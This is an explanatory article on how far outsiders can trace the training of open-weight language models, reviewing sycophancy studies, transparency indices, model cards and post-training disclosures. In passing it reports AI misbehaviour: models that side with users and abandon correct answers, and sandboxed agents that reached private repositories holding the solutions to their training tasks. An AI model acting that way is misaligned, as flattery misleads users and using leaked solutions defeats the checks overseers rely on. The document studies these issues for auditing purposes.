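# How traceable is the training of open-weight AI models, and what is that worth to safety auditors?

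## What is an open-weight release, and what does tracing its training mean?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Examples include Meta's Llama models and DeepSeek's R1. The weights result from a long series of training steps, about which the developer may say much, little or nothing. A model's training record is the set of documents and files that describe what the developer did to it, in what order and with what data. Traceability is the degree to which an outsider can link the model's behavior to particular training steps. Safety auditors, who test models for unsafe behavior, care about traceability because the fix for a fault often depends on its source.

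Suppose an auditor downloads a model and finds that it is sycophantic, meaning that it sides with users' opinions and gives up correct answers when they object. With the weights alone, the auditor can measure how often this happens, inspect the model's internal activations and try to train the behavior away. It is much harder to tell whether the behavior came from web text, from the example answers used to train the model to act as an assistant, or from people who rated agreeable replies too highly.

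Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) could answer part of that question in *Don't Blame The Preferences* because three small model families (OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3) come with checkpoints, saved copies of the weights from successive points in training. They ran three sycophancy tests on each family. Checkpoints from just before preference training, the stage usually suspected of causing sycophancy, already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score of those from just after it, on every test and in every family. In preference training, a model learns from judgments about which of two answers is better. This stage raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. For OLMo 3, the largest rise in agreement with users' opinions (11.7 points) came later, during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

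Checkpoints can show when a behavior appeared, but explaining why it appeared requires the training data. Yang and colleagues extracted from each model a direction in its activations that separates sycophantic from non-sycophantic answers, and scored the training datasets against it. In all three families, the four highest-scoring datasets consisted of example answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage in which a model learns to imitate such examples. From the published recipes, they also estimated that the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples. They could not score responses from the reinforcement learning stages because the data for those stages included only prompts and rewards. In addition, much of the SFT data was written by frontier models with undisclosed recipes. Those models had themselves been through preference training, which may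 therefore have contributed to the sycophancy indirectly, through the SFT data.

The answer also depends on what the auditor means by flattery. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages on multiple-choice questions. Every base model (a model before post-training) already deferred to a claim in the prompt such as "I think the answer is B". The base models largely did not drop a stated answer when the user objected, but every post-trained checkpoint did. In Tülu 3, this second behavior peaked after SFT, and preference training then reduced it. In OLMo 2, it grew at each stage. Yao and colleagues could not determine which part of a training recipe was responsible.

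To trace a model's training, an auditor needs checkpoints from before and after each stage, the examples used in it, and a recipe precise enough to show how often the model was trained on them. If another model wrote the examples, that model's history matters too.

### Open-weight and fully open releases

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers "open-weight" more accurate than the common label "open source" for most downloadable models, since their developers provide the weights without the training code or datasets. Llama, for instance, comes with a restrictive license and code for running the model, but no code for training it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that developers cannot make an open-weight model closed again after releasing it. A fault that an auditor finds after release therefore stays in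 circulation.

A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and recipe, though formal definitions of open source AI differ on how much of the data a developer must publish. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) argues that weights give some insight into why a model produces an output, but that a full inspection also requires the code and either the data or a detailed account of it. The organization campaigns for open source, but the sycophancy studies support this claim.

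Some releases make only part of their training traceable. Tülu 3 has public post-training data and stage checkpoints, but it starts from Llama 3.1, whose pretraining corpus Meta has not released. In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI publish what they call the model flow, meaning every stage, checkpoint, data point and dependency. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes a similar release for six models, with 380 checkpoints and 21.6 terabytes of pretraining data. For the later stages, the team provides the pipelines that generated the data rather than the data itself. An outsider who reruns them will probably get similar examples, but not the ones used in training.

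### How developers make a model, and what they keep

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a vast body of text. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, and the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on an open-weight release from China, trained on 33 trillion. The developer has to set the sources, the share of each, the filters and the learning-rate schedule before such a run, so it has those records whether or not anyone outside sees them. The run also produces loss curves and checkpoints. DeepSeek's engineers mention rolling training back after sudden spikes in the loss, which requires saved checkpoints. Ettinger and colleagues publish both the tokens that Olmo 3 trained on and the 9-trillion-token pool those tokens were selected from, so outsiders can examine the selection as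 well as the result.

Mid-training comes next. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) finds no standard definition of the term and proposes that it mean any intermediate phase between pretraining and post-training, typically on more specialized data such as code, mathematics and text in the form of instructions. Olmo 3's mid-training mix deliberately includes instructions and reasoning traces, and K2-Horizon's includes records of agents at work. Assistant-like behavior can therefore enter a model before post-training begins. Yang and colleagues found that most of the rise in SmolLM3's agreement with users' opinions occurred during mid-training. The records to look for are the data mix, the order of the phases and any averaging of parallel runs.

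Post-training covers everything after that, and makes the model follow instructions, reason, use tools or refuse. It often starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example responses. People used to write many of these responses, but other models now write a large share. For K2-Horizon, they came mainly from two other developers' models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. The K2 Team first trained on all the resulting agent trajectories without checking whether they were correct, then trained again on only the correct ones while lowering the learning rate. A list of the datasets would not show that choice. The developer holds the prompts, the responses, the name of the model that wrote each one, and the filters.

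Preference training uses pairs or rankings of responses, labeled by which one a person or model judged better. A developer can train on the pairs directly, as the developers of all three model families in Yang and colleagues' study did, or first train a reward model, which learns to predict the judgments and then scores new responses. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes training with a reward model. In its formal model, a single parameter sets how hard training pushes toward high-reward responses and away from the starting model, so the same preference data can yield different behavior at different settings. This account is compatible with the findings of Yang and colleagues, who also found that the preferred responses leaned further toward sycophancy than the rejected ones, in all three families, but did not study training against a separate reward model. An auditor would want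 both responses in each pair, the instructions to the raters, the reward model, and how hard training pushed toward high-reward responses.

Reinforcement learning (RL) works by trial and scoring. The model attempts a task several times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the better attempts more likely. K2-Horizon's method assigns attempt *i* the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

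where rᵢ is its score and the mean and standard deviation run over the whole group of attempts. Only relative success counts. If all attempts score the same there is nothing to learn, and the K2 Team discards the group.

The score may come from a reward model or from a verifier, a program or model that checks whether the answer or outcome is correct. Small scoring rules can matter a lot. In one part of K2-Horizon's training, a correct answer to an answerable question earned 1, a wrong answer 0, and declining to answer 0.25. On questions the model should decline, declining earned 1 and any attempt earned 0. An auditor investigating the model's refusals could test whether these rules contributed to them. DeepSeek uses rule-based verifiers for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, the model grades attempts against written rubrics, while RL also trains it as a grader. Because the grader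 changes during the run, reconstructing an old score would require the grader's weights from that point.

RL also produces the most detailed logs. DeepSeek's system stores every command that a model issues in its sandbox, the isolated computer where it practices, together with the result, and engineers can replay any past session. The K2 Team keeps messages, tool calls and reasoning for inspection, but drops raw server responses to save space. Its report also discloses that an access token in the sandboxes initially gave agents accidental access to the team's private repositories, where they could find solutions to their tasks. Nobody could probably have learned that from the weights.

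The case of GPT-4o, a closed model, shows what insiders can do with such records. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why an April 2025 update made the model flatter its users. The company knew which changes it had combined, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed that together they had weakened the primary signal that kept sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment, even with full access.

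Two further steps combine models. In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs or probabilities of a teacher. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers, each a specialist in some domain, and had the student write its own responses while training minimized

L = Σ wᵢ · KL(student ‖ teacherᵢ),

a weighted sum of the distances between the student's token probabilities and each teacher's. Tracing a behavior through this step takes the weights of every teacher, the values wᵢ and the prompts.

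Merging combines the weights of several models arithmetically, in minutes and without new training data. The K2 Team merged five RL specialists this way. On the part of a factual-recall test that rewards a model for not making things up, the base model scored 15.1, the relevant specialist 20.8 and the merged model 34.9. Much of that increase came from a step with no dataset to inspect, so a record of datasets is not enough. The merge record is short (the input models, the merging formula and its settings), but without it the lineage, the chain of models from which the final one descends, cannot be traced back past the merge. The order of steps also varies. K2-Horizon's largest model, for example, went through SFT after RL and merging.

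### Model cards, datasheets and technical reports

The practice of publishing documentation with models goes back to two proposals from 2018. One, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), asked developers to publish a one- to two-page record with each model, covering its intended uses, its limits and its test results, broken down by groups of people. The paper's examples were a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector. The card had a section for training data, but the paper noted that this "may not be possible to provide in practice", and companies did not have to reveal proprietary training techniques.

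*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes documenting each dataset with a datasheet, an idea borrowed from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics. The datasheet's questions cover why and how someone collected the dataset, what it contains, how they cleaned it, and who maintains it. The paper explicitly states that datasheets are not intended to track provenance or versions, or to prove what a dataset contains. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for classifying releases by their components, lists the model card and the data card separately.

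A technical report is a research paper in which the developer describes the model's architecture, data, training and evaluation. These reports have no set length or template, so one may print every reward rule while another covers RL in a paragraph. K2-Horizon's is more than 130 pages long. Technical reports are generally the best place for auditors to start looking for training details, since model cards aren't designed to include them.

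### Four levels of traceability

It helps to grade each training step separately, because a release can document its SFT thoroughly and its RL hardly at all.

1. Described: the developer states that the step took place and roughly how. DeepSeek's account of its ten-odd teachers takes a reader this far.
2. Available: outsiders can obtain the files. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a Swiss fully open model, lists the SFT mixture, the preference pairs and a checkpoint for each post-training stage. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces checkpoints from every major stage, with configurations, data mixtures and code.
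3. Checkable: outsiders can test whether those files, and no others, produced the weights.
4. Measured: someone has compared models with and without the step and found how much the behavior changed.

The gap between the second level and the third is easy to underestimate, because having a dataset and a model does not prove that the model was trained on that dataset, or that the developer left nothing out. Rerunning the training would be the obvious test, but few auditors could afford it. Ettinger and colleagues put the training of their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at about 56 days on 1,024 high-end chips, or $2.75 million at rental prices.

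The fourth level, which attribution requires, is a supported claim that a training choice caused a behavior or changed its rate. Yang and colleagues reach this level for whole training stages by comparing checkpoints, but not for single datasets. They call their dataset scores suggestive rather than causal, and a firmer answer would require retraining without the dataset in question. The fourth level does not depend on the others. Yao and colleagues did not have Meta's post-training data, but they could measure what post-training did to Llama 3.1 because Meta had released the model from before and after it. They could attribute the change to Meta's post-training as a whole, but not to any one part of it.

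## How much do open-weight developers disclose?

Most open-weight developers outline the stages of training but publish little of the data or code behind them. Several groups have measured this since late 2025, and their results agree fairly well on pretraining, but there is little evidence on post-training. Nobody appears to have counted how many developers publish a reward model, a set of verifiers or a complete reinforcement learning recipe, so the best available figures come from scores designed for other purposes.

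### Scores for whole companies

A group led from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) has published the broadest measurement, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, since 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which others build products. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scores 13 companies, using one flagship model from each, on 100 indicators, which are questions about disclosure worth one point or none. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources that go into a model, such as data, labor, computing power and code. The rest cover the model itself and what happens after release.

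Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies for reports on their own practices. Seven sent one, including IBM, AI21 Labs and Meta. The researchers compiled reports on six others, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, from public documents. They used an AI agent to search for material they had overlooked, and reviewed each item it found.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) scored 13 companies on transparency, and their mean score was 40.69 out of 100. Five of them had an open-weight flagship, according to Stanford CRFM's (2025) list of models: IBM (Granite 3.3), AI21 Labs (Jamba 1.6), DeepSeek (R1), Meta (Llama 4) and Alibaba (Qwen 3). These five outscored the eight closed developers on average, but only because IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81. The three best-known open-weight companies, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30, with DeepSeek at 32 and Alibaba at 26. That is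 slightly below the mean of about 35 that the published averages imply for the closed developers.

The scores vary partly because some companies wrote their own reports, and those companies generally scored higher. IBM's 95 points include six indicators on which no other company disclosed enough to score. DeepSeek did not submit a report, so its score reflects only what outsiders could find. Meta did submit one but scored close to DeepSeek.

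The mean score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025, partly because the index changed. Wan and colleagues made several indicators stricter and added new ones, and four companies entered the index for the first time with scores of 32 or less. Without those four, the 2025 mean would be about 49. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, and Meta's score fell by 29 points, to about half its previous level.

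No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Wan and colleagues published their paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that year, but it covers the 2025 assessment. The company scores are therefore older than DeepSeek-V4 and most of the other open-weight models now in use.

### Credit for post-training

Stanford CRFM publishes the evidence and reasoning behind each score, so readers can pick out the indicators that bear on post-training. The table compares ten of them for DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4, drawn from CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* and *Meta Transparency Report*.

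| What the developer has to disclose | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Main sources of new human-generated data | 0 | 0 |
| Instructions to the people who produced it | 0 | 0 |
| Pay, location and protections of those people | 0 | 0 |
| Main sources of synthetic (model-written) data | 1 | 0 |
| Purpose of the synthetic data | 1 | 0 |
| All stages of training | 1 | 0 |
| Objective of each stage | 1 | 0 |
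| Code for training and running the model | 0 | 0 |
| Models from which this one derives | 1 | 1 |
| Capabilities targeted in post-training | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 2 |

DeepSeek and Meta have nearly the same overall score, yet DeepSeek discloses far more about how it trained its model. Meta earned one of its two points for stating that it distilled its Llama 4 models from a larger one, Llama 4 Behemoth, and the other for listing capabilities such as coding and tool use. Much of the evidence in Meta's transparency report comes from the Llama 4 model card. The report marks the stages of training, their objectives and the sources of synthetic data as "Not disclosed".

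DeepSeek earned its points for stages and objectives by outlining R1's post-training, which alternates twice between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It also explained which models wrote the synthetic data. It scored zero three times on human-generated data, although the passage that earned a point for synthetic data mentions human annotators who refined the model's outputs. The scorers found nothing about where this human work came from or what instructions guided it, so an auditor who suspects that annotators introduced a bias into R1's answers cannot check either.

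The index also covers mitigations, the post-training steps intended to reduce risks. DeepSeek received the point for listing them because its paper describes a final round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness. It received no points on three follow-up questions about what risk each step addresses, how the model scored on risk tests before and after the step, and whether outsiders can rerun those tests. An auditor would find the before-and-after results much more useful than the list, because they would show how much the training changed the model's behavior.

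A full score can also contain little information. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* gives Granite 3.3 all five points for human-generated and synthetic data. The two for synthetic data are well earned. IBM names five models that generated the data, including two Mixtral models from Mistral and one of Microsoft's Phi models, and explains that the data was used in SFT and RL for purposes including reasoning, instruction following and harmlessness. An auditor could test those five models for a behavior found in Granite. The other three points rest on a single statement that IBM acquired no new human-generated data, which made the questions about instructions and working conditions inapplicable. Yet IBM also lists Scale among its suppliers of licensed data, apparently meaning Scale AI, which the index gives as an example of a source of human-generated data. The score does not show whether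 people wrote or labeled any of that licensed material.

IBM did better on outside access than DeepSeek and Meta, which name no outside party with direct access to their training data. IBM names Schellman, a firm that audited it against an international standard on AI management.

### Changes from one release to the next

A company score covers only one flagship model, not the rest of the model family. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) applied 24 of the index's indicators to individual releases. Their sample has 41 entries from 17 families, of which 27 are open-weight and 14 are what this field calls open source or reproducible, roughly equivalent to fully open models. They gave credit only for information about pretraining, not instruction tuning, preference training or reinforcement learning.

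The open-weight entries averaged 5.19 points out of 24, and the fully open ones averaged 16.07. The two groups do not overlap, since the best open-weight entries (Llama 1 and the first Falcon models) scored 10 and the worst fully open one (BLOOM) scored 14. Islam and Zaman point out that part of this gap follows from the definitions, because access to data and code both qualifies a model as fully open and earns it points. Individual criteria are more informative than the averages.

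| Pretraining criterion | Open-weight entries that met it (of 27) | Fully open entries that met it (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| All stages | 27 | 14 |
| Objective of each stage | 23 | 14 |
| Amount of data | 23 | 14 |
| Models from which this one derives | 8 | 9 |
| Methods of acquiring data | 5 | 14 |
| Largest public datasets | 1 | 8 |
| Shares of each language | 2 | 0 |
| Shares of each subject area | 0 | 3 |
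| Training code | 0 | 14 |
| Enough detail to obtain the data again | 0 | 14 |
| Overlap between training data and tests | 0 | 0 |

Open-weight developers nearly always report how much data they used but seldom describe what the data was. Even the fully open developers leave gaps, although outsiders can fill some of them by analyzing the released data. In the row on derived models, 19 of the 27 open-weight entries lacked an adequate statement of whether, and how, the base model descended from another model.

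Islam and Zaman also made 24 comparisons between successive releases within ten families. The later release scored lower in 11 of them, higher in six and the same in seven. Across the indicators, they counted 38 losses and 28 gains. A loss may reflect a missing confirmation rather than withdrawn information, because Islam and Zaman credited older documents only where the newer release explicitly stated that they still applied. If a developer kept the same data filters but did not say so, that would count as a loss. A description of last year's filters is also of limited use to an auditor if nobody will confirm that they are still in place.

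Developers can disclose less in later releases, as Meta did after Llama 1. For Llama 1, Meta named seven data sources and the share of each, from Common Crawl (67%) down to Stack Exchange (2%). For Llama 2, it described only a new mix of publicly available sources. The Llama 3.1 report has much more on filtering, but it divides the data into four broad categories, such as code and general knowledge. The three releases scored 10, 6 and 8. OLMo's second and third versions both scored 17, with three gains offsetting three losses, one of which concerned the models from which OLMo derives.

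DeepSeek's pretraining scores fell from 6 for its first three entries to 5, 4 and finally 3 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Yet the DeepSeek-V4 report describes distillation, rubric grading and sandbox logging in some detail, which is a good reason not to treat pretraining scores as a stand-in for post-training disclosure. DeepSeek may be disclosing less about its corpus and more about post-training, and an audit restricted to pretraining could not detect the increase.

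The reliability of the individual scores is uncertain. A language model, GPT-5.6, extracted the evidence and proposed each score. One author then checked every score against the sources, and the other reviewed the resulting records. The second author did not score the entries independently, so there is no measure of how often two people would agree. The gap between open-weight and fully open models is too wide for ordinary coding errors to explain, but such errors could explain a one-point difference between two DeepSeek releases.

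### Fine-tuning data and lineage

The European Open Source AI Index comes closer to covering post-training, because it judges the pretraining corpus ("base model data") separately from the data used to turn the base model into an assistant or another finished product ("end user model data"). When its maintainers updated it on August 27, 2026, the index had more than 120 entries, covering text, image, audio and code models.

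In *How to assess openness of training data*, a guide written for the index, Blankvoort observes that developers often publish a model's fine-tuning data while its base data remains proprietary. One reason is that some developers build on another organization's model. At least 17 entries in the index from organizations other than Meta, including Stanford's Alpaca and the Allen Institute's Tülu, start from one of Meta's Llama models, whose pretraining data only Meta can publish. None of the three Llama entries in Islam and Zaman's audit had enough detail for outsiders to obtain that data again. For models built on Llama, post-training can therefore be easier to trace than pretraining.

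The advantage disappears when the starting model has already been post-trained. Blankvoort argues that openness then requires the data from every round of fine-tuning, and that developers frequently claim full openness while leaving some of it out. For example, NVIDIA built Llama Nemotron on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Skywork-OR1 starts from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an Alibaba Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to reproduce R1's reasoning. To trace a behavior in Skywork-OR1 to its source, an auditor might need records from Skywork, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

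The index lists the base model as unspecified, unknown or undisclosed for 13 entries, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and xAI's Grok 2, and adds a question mark to the base model of two more. In some of these cases, the developer may have trained its own base model and never released it separately.

The index has a lenient standard for data disclosure. Blankvoort distinguishes four things a developer might publish: a list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method, or the full dataset. Any one of them counts as satisfactory. A list of sources helps a copyright holder find out whether a developer used their work, but it is little help to a safety auditor, who needs the full dataset to find the examples that taught a model to flatter its users.

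Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looks at a smaller sample and reaches a bleaker conclusion, that none of the sixteen notable open releases in its table ships the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. The ten points printed with the table are the Initiative's older definition for software, which covers matters such as source code, redistribution and license terms but does not mention training data. Mozilla's conclusion makes sense only under the Initiative's separate definition for AI, which does cover data. The transparency index borrows two conditions from the AI definition: the developer must list all publicly available training data, and all data obtainable from third parties, and say where to get it.

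The result also depends on which sixteen releases Mozilla chose. All 14 fully open entries in Islam and Zaman's audit met the requirement based on those two conditions, and Mozilla's introduction praises a Swiss national model released with its weights, data and training code. The result fairly describes prominent releases, but would be wrong if applied to every downloadable model.

### Model cards on Hugging Face

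Most people who download a model see only its model card. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) analyzed the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights, as of January 11, 2026. They found a card for 498 models, an explicit license for 425, safety-specific fields for 376 and an acceptable use policy for 106.

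They searched the cards for words associated with the risk categories of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Terms about information security appeared for 288 models, terms about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for 256, and terms about harmful bias for 183. A keyword search can show that a card mentions a risk, but not that the card contains anything an auditor could use. Chae and colleagues similarly complain that many cards warn that a model may produce harmful content but don't describe how anyone tested for it or how the model failed.

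User demand does not seem to produce better model cards. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related terms a card contained. Who developed the model mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google had many such terms, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models, which make up about a fifth of the sample, had few.

Chae and colleagues' more important finding for traceability is that developers often train on text, preferences or feedback generated by other models, and their cards rarely record this in any standard form. They call this hidden heritage. Someone who downloads such a model cannot tell whether its way of refusing requests came from its developer or from another company's model. Chae and colleagues judged this from reading the cards, and did not include provenance among the four features whose frequency they tabulated. The finding is consistent with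 Islam and Zaman's study, which credited few open-weight entries for naming the models they derive from.

Earlier studies of model documentation had similar findings. Chae and colleagues cite work from 2023 and 2024 to support the view that sections on bias, risks and limitations are optional and often underdeveloped. Islam and Zaman cite a study by Pepe and colleagues (2026), which followed documentation on Hugging Face over time and found persistent gaps on datasets, bias, licenses and terms of use. Almost all popular models now have a model card, but the cards are still often incomplete.

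### Reward models, scoring rules and samples

None of these instruments scores reward models or RL recipes directly. In the transparency index, no indicator on how a company builds its model covers the reward model, the verifiers, the preference pairs or the settings of the RL algorithm. The scoring guidance mentions reward models under energy use and carbon emissions, where a company should make clear whether its figures include training them. The European index has categories for data, weights and training code, but none specifically for rewards. Chae and colleagues searched for safety terms, and Islam and Zaman deliberately excluded post-training.

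The transparency index comes closest to covering this with its two indicators on stages and objectives. CRFM gives an example of an adequate answer for each indicator, and the one for this part of training is "RLHF aligns model outputs with human preference judgments" (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). A developer could earn the point with such a sentence, but an auditor investigating sycophancy would learn nothing from it about the raters' preferences or the reward model. The indicator for code has a similar weakness, since the code a company releases need not match the code it used.

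Yes-or-no scoring can also make a developer look more secretive than it is, because a nearly complete disclosure can score zero, the same as no disclosure. Meta reported that pretraining Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but Islam and Zaman awarded no point because Meta had not explained how it measured or estimated the figure. Meta also reported how much of several important benchmarks appeared in the training data, but received no point because the criterion requires that information for every capability test.

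Similar totals can also reflect different disclosures. On the 24 criteria that Islam and Zaman used, CRFM's scores for Llama 4 add up to 7, close to the 8 that Islam and Zaman gave Llama 3.1. Both models received points on only two of the same criteria, the amount of data and the owner of the computing cluster. Most of Llama 4's points were for facts about data collection, such as the name of Meta's web crawler. Llama 3.1's points were mainly for data processing, training stages and objectives, which are far more useful for explaining a model's behavior.

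Different scorers can also reach different results from the same document. CRFM's scores for DeepSeek-R1 on those 24 criteria total 9, while Islam and Zaman gave 5 to DeepSeek-V3 Base, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. That four-point gap is large, since the average open-weight model scores about five. Some of the difference is justified, because CRFM considered the whole of R1's training and drew on company web pages about data processing. But CRFM also gave DeepSeek a point for disclosing who provided its computing power, because the V3 report refers to "our cluster". Islam and Zaman relied on the same report and gave no point.

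The choice of sample affects the results at least as much. Five open-weight companies are too few to support general claims about open-weight developers, and including or excluding IBM changes their average by more than ten points. The transparency index also classifies companies by their flagship model, so it counts Mistral as a closed developer because it scored the company on Mistral Medium 3, even though Mistral has released the weights of many models. Islam and Zaman normally required a technical report, which favors well-documented releases. All 41 of their entries received credit for describing the stages of pretraining, which might not have been the case if they had included Llama 4. Chae and colleagues selected by downloads and Mozilla by prominence, so all of these figures probably underrepresent the many fine-tuned variants that small teams publish.

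## What do leading releases say about post-training?

Developers of the leading open-weight models explain which post-training algorithms they used, and some print the equations. They publish far less about the example answers, practice tasks and scoring rules that went into those algorithms. By DeepSeek's account, these inputs matter more than the algorithms. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the September report on a later model in the V4 family, reports that the company introduced no new post-training algorithm and spent almost all its effort on synthesizing tasks and building environments for agents to practice in. It attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" to the data and environments. Those gains are in performance, but habits such as refusing or flattering come from the same inputs.

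The table compares two open-weight releases, DeepSeek-V4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with two fully open ones, K2-Horizon and OLMo 3. "Described" means the developer explains what it did, "reproducible" means outsiders have the tools to make similar material, and "released" means outsiders can download the material itself.

| Ingredient | DeepSeek-V4 | Kimi K3 | K2-Horizon | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
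| SFT prompts and responses | Described in a phrase | Stage described, data not fully public | Reproducible | Released |
| Teacher models | Described | Described | Named, main two downloadable | Their outputs released |
| Preference data | A few human annotations mentioned | Not fully public | Reproducible, for two small models | Released |
| RL tasks | Described | Described | Reproducible | Released |
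| Reward models and verifiers | Described | Not fully public | Reproducible | Rewards released |
| Algorithm and settings | Described, with settings left to earlier papers | Described | Released | Released |
| Checkpoints between stages | None announced for the specialists | None announced | Released | Released |

The open-weight columns need a closer look because "described" covers anything from a single adjective to a page of equations. K2-Horizon's column does too, because "reproducible" means different things for different parts of its data.

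### What the algorithms depend on

DeepSeek trained V4's specialist models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which, like K2-Horizon's method, scores each attempt against the average of its group.

K2-Horizon's rule for answerable questions, which gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.25 for declining, shows how much this matters. Suppose that eight attempts at a hard question produce one correct answer, six wrong ones and one refusal to answer. The average score is about 0.16, so declining beats the average and becomes more likely. On an easier question with four correct answers, three wrong ones and one refusal, the average is about 0.53, and declining becomes less likely. More generally, if *c* is the share of attempts that are correct and *d* the share that decline, training favors declining when

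0.25 > c + 0.25d, or equivalently c / (1 − d) < 0.25.

Under this rule, the model learns to decline questions on which fewer than a quarter of its attempted answers are correct. The same rule will produce a more cautious model if the questions are harder. An auditor who knows that a developer used GRPO and knows the scoring rule still needs the prompts and the model's success rate on them to predict whether training made the model more or less likely to decline.

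DeepSeek combined those specialists through on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from teachers' supervision of its own responses. What the student learns similarly depends on which teacher supervised which prompts. The formula in *DeepSeek-V4* gives each teacher a weight, which DeepSeek says typically reflects that teacher's importance, but the paper does not report the weights. DeepSeek also says that the student learns selectively from whichever expert suits the task, and that its system sorts training samples by teacher. This suggests that each prompt went to one teacher, though the formula alone does not show it. An auditor studying how V4 responds to requests for dangerous advice would want to know which specialist supervised training on those requests.

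The term "on-policy distillation" also covers different procedures, so it doesn't tell someone enough to reproduce either model. DeepSeek compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at each position. Looking only at the token the student chose takes less compute, but it gave noisy estimates and often made training unstable. According to ArXivIQ's summary of *Kimi K3*, Moonshot used a method closer to this single-token approach, turning the teacher's probabilities into a reward and capping the reward to limit the noise.

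### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek trained each specialist first with SFT and then with GRPO. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the SFT examples only as high-quality and domain-specific. It does not give the number of examples or explain who or what wrote the prompts and answers. It describes the RL prompts just as briefly.

Instead of listing GRPO's settings, DeepSeek says it kept them "closely aligned" with its earlier research and cites two of its papers from 2025. It describes the specialists' training as an adaptation of the pipeline for DeepSeek-V3.2, the previous model. An outsider could assemble a plausible set of values from the older papers but could not confirm that V4 used them, because "closely aligned" allows for any change that the engineers considered minor.

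DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, each with a different length penalty and context limit. Its description of this training includes the complete template for calling tools, which anyone who runs the model needs, and the full text of an instruction that DeepSeek adds to the prompt for maximum effort. The description omits the size of the penalties, which matters mainly to someone who wants to know why the model reasons at such length or stops too soon.

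The reward model is the most unusual part of DeepSeek's pipeline. For tasks that a program cannot check, the company dropped the usual separate reward model and had the model itself grade attempts against rubrics. DeepSeek reports that this took only a "minimal set of diverse human annotations" and produced highly robust scores.

DeepSeek doesn't say how many annotations it used for V4, and it publishes neither the rubrics nor the annotators' instructions. These omissions matter more because V4 grades its own answers instead of relying on a separate reward model. If V4 already tended toward agreeable answers, it could have graded them generously and strengthened that tendency. A well-written rubric might have prevented this, but without seeing the rubrics, an auditor can't tell whether DeepSeek anticipated the problem.

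Some influences on a model's behavior come from neither data nor rewards. DeepSeek's computing cluster can interrupt any running job to free hardware for more urgent work. Short answers are more likely to finish before an interruption, so restarting unfinished answers from scratch would leave too many short ones in the training data and teach the model to be brief. To avoid this, DeepSeek built a system that saves every token as the model generates it and resumes interrupted answers where they left off. Few auditors would think to ask about job scheduling, and they could not have found the bias from a record of datasets and reward rules. Because of the fix, DeepSeek also had, at least for a time, a token-by-token log of what its models wrote during RL.

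### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and promised in its launch post to explain the training in a technical report. It published the report, *Kimi K3* (2026), with the weights on July 27. Moonshot's statement about the release, republished by 华尔街见闻 as *Kimi K3开放日* ("Kimi K3 Open Day"), also presents three pieces of infrastructure software. MoonEP handles communication between chips during training, FlashKDA speeds up part of the attention mechanism, and AgentENV runs the sandboxes in which the model trains.

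After SFT, Moonshot trained specialists in three domains (general tasks, agent work and coding) at three levels of reasoning effort, and distilled all nine into the final model. Moonshot built all nine itself, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary on the release, so the lineage stays within the company at this step. This doesn't establish where the SFT examples came from, and they could include answers written by another company's model.

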